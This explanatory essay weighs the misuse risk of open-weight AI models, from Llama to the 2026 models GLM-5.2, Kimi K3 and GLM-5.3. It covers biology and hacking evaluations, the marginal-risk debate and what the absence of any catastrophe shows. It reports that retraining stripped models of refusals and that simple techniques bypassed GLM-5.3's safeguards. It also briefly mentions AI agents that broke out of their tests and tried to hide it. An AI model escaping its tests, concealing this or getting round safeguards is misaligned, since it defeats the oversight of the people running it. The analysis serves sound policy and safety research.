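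OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. OpenAI did not retrain its competitors' models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. If so, gpt-oss added even less risk than the comparison suggests.

If every developer measures risk this way, each new open model may look acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but together the releases can give the public access to much more dangerous models. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by also asking whether its model reached the High threshold, which doesn't depend on what competitors have published. Anyone who thinks o3 was already above that threshold will be less reassured, because OpenAI's main evidence is that the retrained model was no better than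 o3.

OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by removing hazardous text from its training data and using about half as much of several biology datasets. This seems to have had little effect. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as one might expect from the results of o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way.

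Meta has published no comparable test of Llama. The gpt-oss result suggests that Llama 3 would also have stayed below the threshold, since gpt-oss was a year newer and much better at reasoning, and OpenAI's own training methods could not push it over. The comparison is imperfect because Llama 3.1 405B may have stored more facts, even though it was worse at reasoning. It has more than three times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, which answered only 16.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. But a model that can search the web relies less on stored facts, so it would be surprising if this had changed the result.

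### The open models of 2026

Open models have since become much stronger than any Llama. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5 from the previous August. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

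Both open models have therefore probably passed the general level of capability at which Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their stronger biological safeguards in mid-2025. Science is not an obvious weak point for them either. On a set of expert-level science problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. These are general science problems, so the scores don't prove that the models could help a novice make a weapon. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them than the American models did. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, but not whether its answers were right.

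Refusals are a weak protection in any open model, and these models refuse less often to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on dangerous biology questions. The most cautious refused almost all of them, and no open model came close to that rate. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten practical tasks in writing attack code.

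In hacking, the best open models were still well below Mythos Preview in the summer of 2026. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable hosted models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

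The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, an exercise that would take a human expert around 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Two years earlier, Meta's Llama 3 models had failed to exploit a single machine. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be much harder to attack. But many small organisations are not well run, and an attacker can try again cheaply. AISI estimated that a long run of this exercise cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and $85 with the Claude models used for comparison.

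Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. AISI had already found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of similar ability would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because the jump in April was unusually large. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version, on 23 October, after the tests of Kimi K3.

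The known misuse of these model families is ordinary criminal use, such as the VOLTA program and altered models offered for cyberattacks. In a pilot test published in July, researchers at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no safeguards left on abliterated open models, but they tested what the models would answer, not whether terrorists had used them. No public report has tied any of the 2026 models to a mass-casualty attack.

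It is early to conclude much from that. Recorded Future's report connecting CopyCop to Llama 3 came out 17 months after Meta released the model, and by December 2026 GLM-5.2 had been available for less than six months.

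## What the absence of a catastrophe can and cannot show

People have run Llama models on their own computers for nearly four years without a known catastrophe. A short calculation shows that this record barely helps to decide whether open release is safe or Llama was too weak to cause a catastrophe. But it is strong evidence against some 2023 predictions about propaganda.

### The case for open release

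Meta made its fullest case for open release in a July 2024 letter from Mark Zuckerberg that accompanied Llama 3.1. He argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because many outsiders can examine them. He also thought that governments and large institutions, which have more computing power, could use the same models to hold off people with bad intentions. Both arguments would apply to powerful models as well as weak ones.

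*The LLaMA is out of the bag* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), written by two Princeton computer scientists a few days after the first LLaMA leaked, made a narrower argument. It argued that propagandists already produce lies very cheaply, and that their main problem is getting people to see and believe them, which a machine that makes lies cheaper doesn't solve. GPT-J, only slightly less capable, had been free to download for years, and the only documented malicious use of such models was a research study. People had caught plenty of misuse that wasn't malicious, including students who cheated on homework and a university that used a chatbot to write condolences after a shooting. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people would have noticed malicious use too if it had been common.

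They proposed a test: if no reports of malicious misuse appeared over the next few months, people should rethink the risk. They didn't say that Meta should publish its models, because misuse was only one consideration.

A weaker argument, about spam, relied on a paper that claimed scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. Narayanan and Kapoor later added a correction because the researcher Jenna Burrell had pointed out that nobody had found evidence of this in the field and that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. If scammers do try to be believed, better text helps them more than the pair first assumed.

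A year later a larger group set out how to judge such claims. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had 25 authors, one of them from Meta. They proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open weights, which work like this for phishing emails written with Llama:

1. Name the threat and the attacker, for example a lone scammer who wants bank passwords.
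2. Describe the risk without open models. Scammers already wrote such emails by hand or with ChatGPT.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, which block many phishing emails whoever wrote them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. The makers of spam filters can use language models as well.
6. State the assumptions, for example that models will not become much better at long, personal conversations.

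The group applied the steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Those six might still be right about the danger, but they didn't show that open models had increased it.

The group also applied its method to two cases. It judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers and defenders had used automated tools for that for years. It judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people with no skill make them, and some run on a phone. The second result counts against open models, so supporters of open release can't use the method to dismiss every harm.

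Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their six-step risk assessment doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle whether to release a model, and that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The low risk rating for software flaws also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

The US government reached a similar position that summer. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on such matters, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency counted a risk as marginal only if open models made it greater than closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and existing open models did. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be needed. NTIA's *Policy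 Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights "at this time" and recommended monitoring them.

NTIA's endorsement is provisional. It said its report offered little insight into future models, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. It warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after someone had released a dangerous model. It also rejected using marginal risk to argue that an unsafe open model is acceptable as long as equally unsafe systems exist.

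### The critics' case

In the best-known early paper on the other side, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models likely to appear in the near future could be so dangerous that developers should not publish them, at least at first. The paper was not mainly about Llama, and the absence of a catastrophe involving Llama 2 is not evidence against its claim about future models.

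Critics' main argument is that nobody can undo a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that open models spread useful tools and help research, but argues that current rules are inadequate for models that developers can't recall. People may not find out that such a model is dangerous until it has already done damage.

Hosted models may also deter misuse in a way that equally capable open models don't. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers who used the best hosted models risked exposing their techniques and targets to defenders. Saxe thinks this risk limited their use of AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 has removed it. Saxe probably overstates how much it limited them, since Cisco's researchers collected prompts from criminals who were using Claude Code and Codex, though those criminals were presumably the less careful ones.

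By September 2026 the critics could cite a specific open model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for Anthropic. They found that it could build complete, working attacks on software without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a reason to stress the danger. However, it acknowledged that defenders could use GLM-5.3 too, and CAISI had published its own assessment of the model's hacking ability 12 days earlier.

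*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a blog post published in 2025 after Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The post still ends up defending open release. Its estimate is an average over many possible futures, and in nearly all of them nobody dies this way in a given year. The estimate rests on a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID, which killed around 30 million people by the post's count. With COVID's death toll, a 0.1% chance would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance closer to 1 in 300, or some allowance for pandemics worse than COVID.

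Even so, the post advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. It argues that open models help outside researchers work on safety and make the public more aware of AI, and that this probably saves more lives than the weapons would take. Someone who thinks takeover is much less likely than the post's 30% could accept its estimate of deaths and reach the opposite conclusion.

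### How both sides have moved

Zuckerberg narrowed his position a year after his letter, writing in a post about superintelligence that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Meta has since published Muse Spark Open, so it evidently considers that model safe enough to release openly.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now call attacks on computer systems an urgent risk and say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in such areas. They think it plausible, though not certain, that AI agents will tip the balance towards attackers. The low rating of 2024 depended on this not happening. They still believe that dangerous behaviour becomes public while the harm is small, and cite the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of their tests and were bad at hiding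 it.

Elizabeth Seger, lead author on the critics' paper, said in an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026) that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from concentrating in a few hands. This is compatible with thinking that some models are too dangerous to publish. A prominent critic and Meta's chief executive now agree on the main benefit of open models and agree that not every model should be open, though they may still disagree a great deal about which ones should be.

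### Three explanations of the quiet record

At least three explanations fit the absence of a catastrophe, and they differ over what happens once open models are much stronger:

| Explanation | Why Llama caused no catastrophe | What to expect from much stronger open models |
|---|---|---|
| Safe release | Attackers need materials, skill and money as well as a model, and defenders use models too | Still no catastrophe |
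| Weak models | Llama could not help enough | A real chance of one |
| Few attackers | Hardly anyone both wants mass deaths and lacks only what a model can supply | Long quiet periods, but no guarantee |

Both explanations can be partly true. Llama was weak by the standard of the tests in 2024, and perhaps few people wanted to use it for mass murder.

Some evidence supports the idea that there are few attackers. A commenter on the 2025 post recalled a contest run by the security expert Bruce Schneier for plots in which terrorists do a lot of damage with few resources. People thought of many, but terrorists have used very few of them. This suggests that attacks are limited by a shortage of people who want to do as much damage as possible, and a language model doesn't supply such people.

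In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax. It had money and trained scientists but failed, apparently because it couldn't get the biology right. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. A model that could explain why a culture had gone wrong might have given the cult the help it lacked.

If a group that would attempt a catastrophic attack appears about once in 30 years, the chance that one appears in any given three years is about 10%. The group would then have to choose an open model, get useful answers from it and carry out the attack. So three years without a catastrophe would be likely even if such groups exist and a good enough model would help them.

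### What three quiet years are worth

Suppose catastrophes from open models happen at random, at a constant average rate. The chance of seeing none is then

**chance of no catastrophe = e^(−rate × years)**

where *e* is about 2.718. To find the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for the rate. The answer is about 3 divided by the number of years, which statisticians call the rule of three. It is the upper end of a 95% confidence limit. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about one a year. Counting from the leak to December 2026 gives nearly four years and brings the limit down to 0.8 a year.

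That is a very weak limit, because few people on either side thought Llama would cause a catastrophe every year. A rate of one every ten years would be intolerable for almost any other product, but it falls well within the limit. At that rate, the chance of three years without a catastrophe is e^(−0.3), or 0.74.

The same arithmetic shows how much the record should change someone's opinion. Someone might start out thinking the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1 catastrophes a year or zero. Three years without a catastrophe are certain if the rate is zero and 74% likely if it is 0.1. The probability of the higher rate should therefore fall from 50% to 43% (0.74 divided by 1.74), and the probability of zero should rise to 57%.

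| True rate per year | Chance of three quiet years | Probability of this rate afterwards, starting from even odds against zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 49% |
| 1 in 300 | 99% | Just under 50% |

The last row uses the higher reading of the 2025 post, which gives 100,000 deaths a year. Even if that estimate is right, three years without a catastrophe would be almost certain, and ruling the estimate out would take about 900 such years.

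The calculation also overstates what the record shows, because it assumes a constant rate. If the danger depends on what a model can do, the years in which people had only weak models provide very little evidence of safety. Suppose the true rate is zero below the capability threshold and 0.1 a year above it. If the Llama models were all below the threshold, their record would be the same as if every model were harmless.

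Assume that the three explanations start out equally likely and that "few attackers" means a catastrophe about once a century. The first two explanations then make three years without a catastrophe certain, and "few attackers" makes them 97% likely. After three such years, the probabilities are 33.7%, 33.7% and 32.7%. These results depend far more on the starting odds than on anything that happened between 2023 and 2026.

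Open models above the threshold have a much shorter record, which began in April 2026 if DeepSeek V4 Pro was the first of them. Seven months without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about five a year. If the rate were 0.1 a year, there would be a 94% chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time.

We can't learn much from the record, but that doesn't mean the danger is large. The figures are as consistent with no catastrophes at all as they are with one every ten years. Anyone who thinks the danger is substantial needs other evidence, such as tests of what the models can do.

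### Where the record does count

A forecast of frequent, visible events is much easier to test. If someone expects ten large campaigns a year, there should be about 30 in three years. Finding only a handful counts against the forecast, even allowing for some that went unnoticed.

This is roughly what happened to the prediction that Llama-class models would bring a flood of disinformation. CopyCop probably used Llama to fill its sites, but it had operated without Llama before, and its methods hardly changed. The Dolphin accounts on X posted 130,000 replies, which got almost no likes. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the bottleneck, at least for models of this kind.

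Narayanan and Kapoor were less right about detection. Their colleague Matt Salganik had asked whether malicious use might simply be harder to see, noting that wildlife biologists adjust their counts for species that hide well. They answered that this was possible but implausible, because software can spot machine-written text fairly well in bulk and evading it might cost more than writing by hand. In practice, investigators have mostly relied on operators' mistakes, so a good deal of fraud could be going unseen. Propaganda is less likely to escape notice because it has to reach the public to work.

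Narayanan and Kapoor's test had a mixed result. Reports of malicious use arrived within months, including criminal chatbots and Chub's scenarios about children, but not the wave that others had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor had also thought personalised conversation was a bigger threat than cheap text, for both propaganda and fraud. There is very little evidence on that point, because private scam conversations are among the hardest uses to observe.

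The record also shows that open weights have caused some harm. Chub used Llama to sell text that hosted providers refused to supply, and someone wrote code for a surveillance tool built around Llama 3.1. NTIA mentions that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login credentials, though the cautious wording makes this weak evidence. Kapoor and colleagues discuss sexual images that victimized real people, which were made with open image models rather than Llama.

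Someone who predicted in 2023 that ordinary crime would continue much as before, with some new sexual content and a few embarrassing cases involving foreign governments, would have been largely right. But that forecast had no bearing on whether a future model could help someone start a pandemic.

### The charge that critics keep moving the threshold

Defenders of open models complain that critics warn of disaster when a model is released and, when nothing much happens, say the next model is the dangerous one. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then published it nine months later. 4o4-ai summarises a 2026 post in which Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes the alarm over open models and Claude Mythos as a repeat of earlier cycles. Lambert added that downloading the weights isn't enough to reproduce what a model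 can do, because running it well takes computing power and other software.

Some people suspect commercial motives behind calls to ban open-weight models. Lawfare relays a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. The source is anonymous, but the companies' interest in a ban is obvious. Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, also has a commercial interest, because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run them.

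The charge of raising false alarms is fair against anyone who predicted widespread misuse of LLaMA and now predicts a disaster from the latest model with the same confidence. It doesn't apply to Seger and colleagues, who warned about highly capable models from the beginning. If danger does begin at some level of ability, a nervous observer would raise several false alarms before a correct one. Those false alarms are a reason to trust the observer less, but they are only weak evidence that the next model is harmless.

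Critics can answer the charge by committing themselves in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI did this by writing down their biological thresholds before any of their models reached them, although words like "significantly" leave plenty of room for argument. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* takes a similar approach to policy. Nearly all of its proposed measures would apply only if the US government first concluded, perhaps after standard tests, that open models posed an unacceptable biological risk. In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* set out nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen, but they can't be checked until there has been one.

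### The charge that defenders generalise from weak models

Critics reply that supporters of open release are applying Llama's record to unrelated models. They are right about biology. The Llama models could not do what GLM-5.3 does in biology, so their record does not show that GLM-5.3 is safe.

Lambert made a better argument because he started from a strong model. Early in the autumn of 2026, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. He concluded that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, incidents would have increased as existing trends accelerated, but the world would have been more or less fine. He also noted that the critics had made a prediction that could be proved wrong. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals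 or hostile states. Anthropic had written only that the consequences "could be severe", which is much harder to prove wrong.

A rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, followed in what people in the industry called Black October. Lambert (2026) revisited his claim at the end of that month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but said he was nervous, and that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. His first version shows that a month or so of quiet is weak evidence, and he deserves credit for checking it in public.

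It is hard to say how much of this trouble came from open models. Microsoft's November security update fixed 1,252 vulnerabilities, according to Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026), but that number partly reflects how hard defenders are looking. Fasano and colleagues say trusted organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, a closed model. Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, describes a November in which a fault grounded every flight in the United States and customers of several banks couldn't withdraw money. He blames AI-equipped attackers, old software and rushed repairs. The banks blamed a software bug, so some of these failures may have involved no attacker.

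Even a report that seems to name open models may not show that one was used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at Dream, a security company, found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model, so the phrase "open-source AI agents" doesn't establish whether the attackers used open weights.

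A powerful model also doesn't complete an attack by itself. Lambert cites Epoch AI, whose staff used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to put such a page online and get the right people to visit it, but that is much easier than growing a virus in a laboratory. If stronger open models do cause serious harm, it would probably appear first in hacking.

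### Whether past technologies are a guide

People on both sides argue from history. Encryption, the internet and free hacking tools all caused alarm, and society adapted to them. NTIA suggested in 2024 that AI might simply continue a long trend of attack tools becoming easier to get. Metasploit, a free program of ready-made attacks, has been available for over 20 years, and defenders use it to test their own systems.

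These precedents are useful where the new tool resembles the old one. They were a good guide to propaganda, because lies were already easy to produce. Propagandists had always lacked an audience, and Llama didn't give them one. The precedents were a poor guide to sexual images, where the new tools made things much worse even though Photoshop had looked like a close precedent. People who wanted fake nudes of a classmate had lacked the skill to make them, and the image models removed that obstacle.

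When assessing a new model, it helps to ask which obstacle to misuse it removes and whether another remains. A 2025 trial suggests that laboratory work was the remaining obstacle, as of the middle of that year, for novices who wanted a biological weapon. Would-be hackers often lacked skill and patience, and the models of 2026 supply both. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore more reassuring about biology, for now, than about hacking.

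There is no good historical example of a technology that could cause mass casualties, cost almost nothing to copy and was available to everybody. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, and dangerous pathogens need a laboratory. If a downloadable model ever replaced one of those requirements, older tools would be a poor guide to the consequences.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Waiting for a catastrophe is a slow and terrible way to find out whether open release is safe. One clear case in which an open model gave an attacker help they could not have got elsewhere would immediately refute the claim that it is. But it would take 30 years without a catastrophe to rule out an average rate of one every ten years, and nobody will be using the same models for that long.

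Capability tests work faster, if the testers do what an attacker would do. Retraining a model for harm, as Wallace and colleagues did, can show whether that model is too weak. It would help assess the other two explanations only if testers found a strong open model and then watched what people did with it. The best single study would probably have novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with a retrained open model from 2026, and compare them with a control group that had only the internet. If the model made a large difference, "weak models" would become the more worrying explanation of Llama's record.

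One test before release is not enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that other people may make a model more dangerous after release and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes matching the evaluation to the model's capability and asking whether release is safe under current conditions, including the defences in place. For example, a model that would be dangerous while companies sell synthetic DNA without checking the buyer might be acceptable once they check.

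Researchers could estimate the number of attackers from hosted providers' records. The providers could publish how many people kept asking for help with biological weapons after a refusal, and how many of them the authorities then judged to be serious. The figures would miss anyone careful enough to avoid a hosted model, and would include some harmless users, such as students and novelists. Still, five serious cases in a billion users would support a very different view from five hundred. The number of attackers could also change, as the 2025 post raises the possibility that one widely reported attack would inspire others, which has happened with mass shootings in the United States.

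Failed attempts would be particularly informative. When police arrest somebody for planning a mass-casualty attack, they could record which models were on the suspect's computer and what the suspect had asked them. Useless answers would suggest that the models were too weak to help, while useful answers followed by failure in the laboratory would be evidence that open release is safe. If hardly any suspects had tried a model, the absence of a catastrophe is probably due to how few people want to use one for this purpose.

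Evidence should come soonest from hacking, because it happens often. Suppose there were 20 serious AI-assisted break-ins a year, and strong open models doubled the number to 40. A single year would usually be enough to see the difference, provided investigators recorded which model was used. If Saxe's argument about deterrence is right, skilled attackers should move from hosted models to open ones now that the open ones are good enough. If seized machines and server logs from 2027 still show mostly Claude and ChatGPT use, fear of exposure was not deterring many people.

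NTIA asked the government to track how long open models take to match closed ones, and AISI has since measured that gap for hacking. While the gap lasts, misuse of the best hosted models gives some warning of what open models will soon make possible, and defenders have a few months to act on it. If open models catch up completely, that warning disappears, and the first evidence about a new capability may come from people nobody can monitor.
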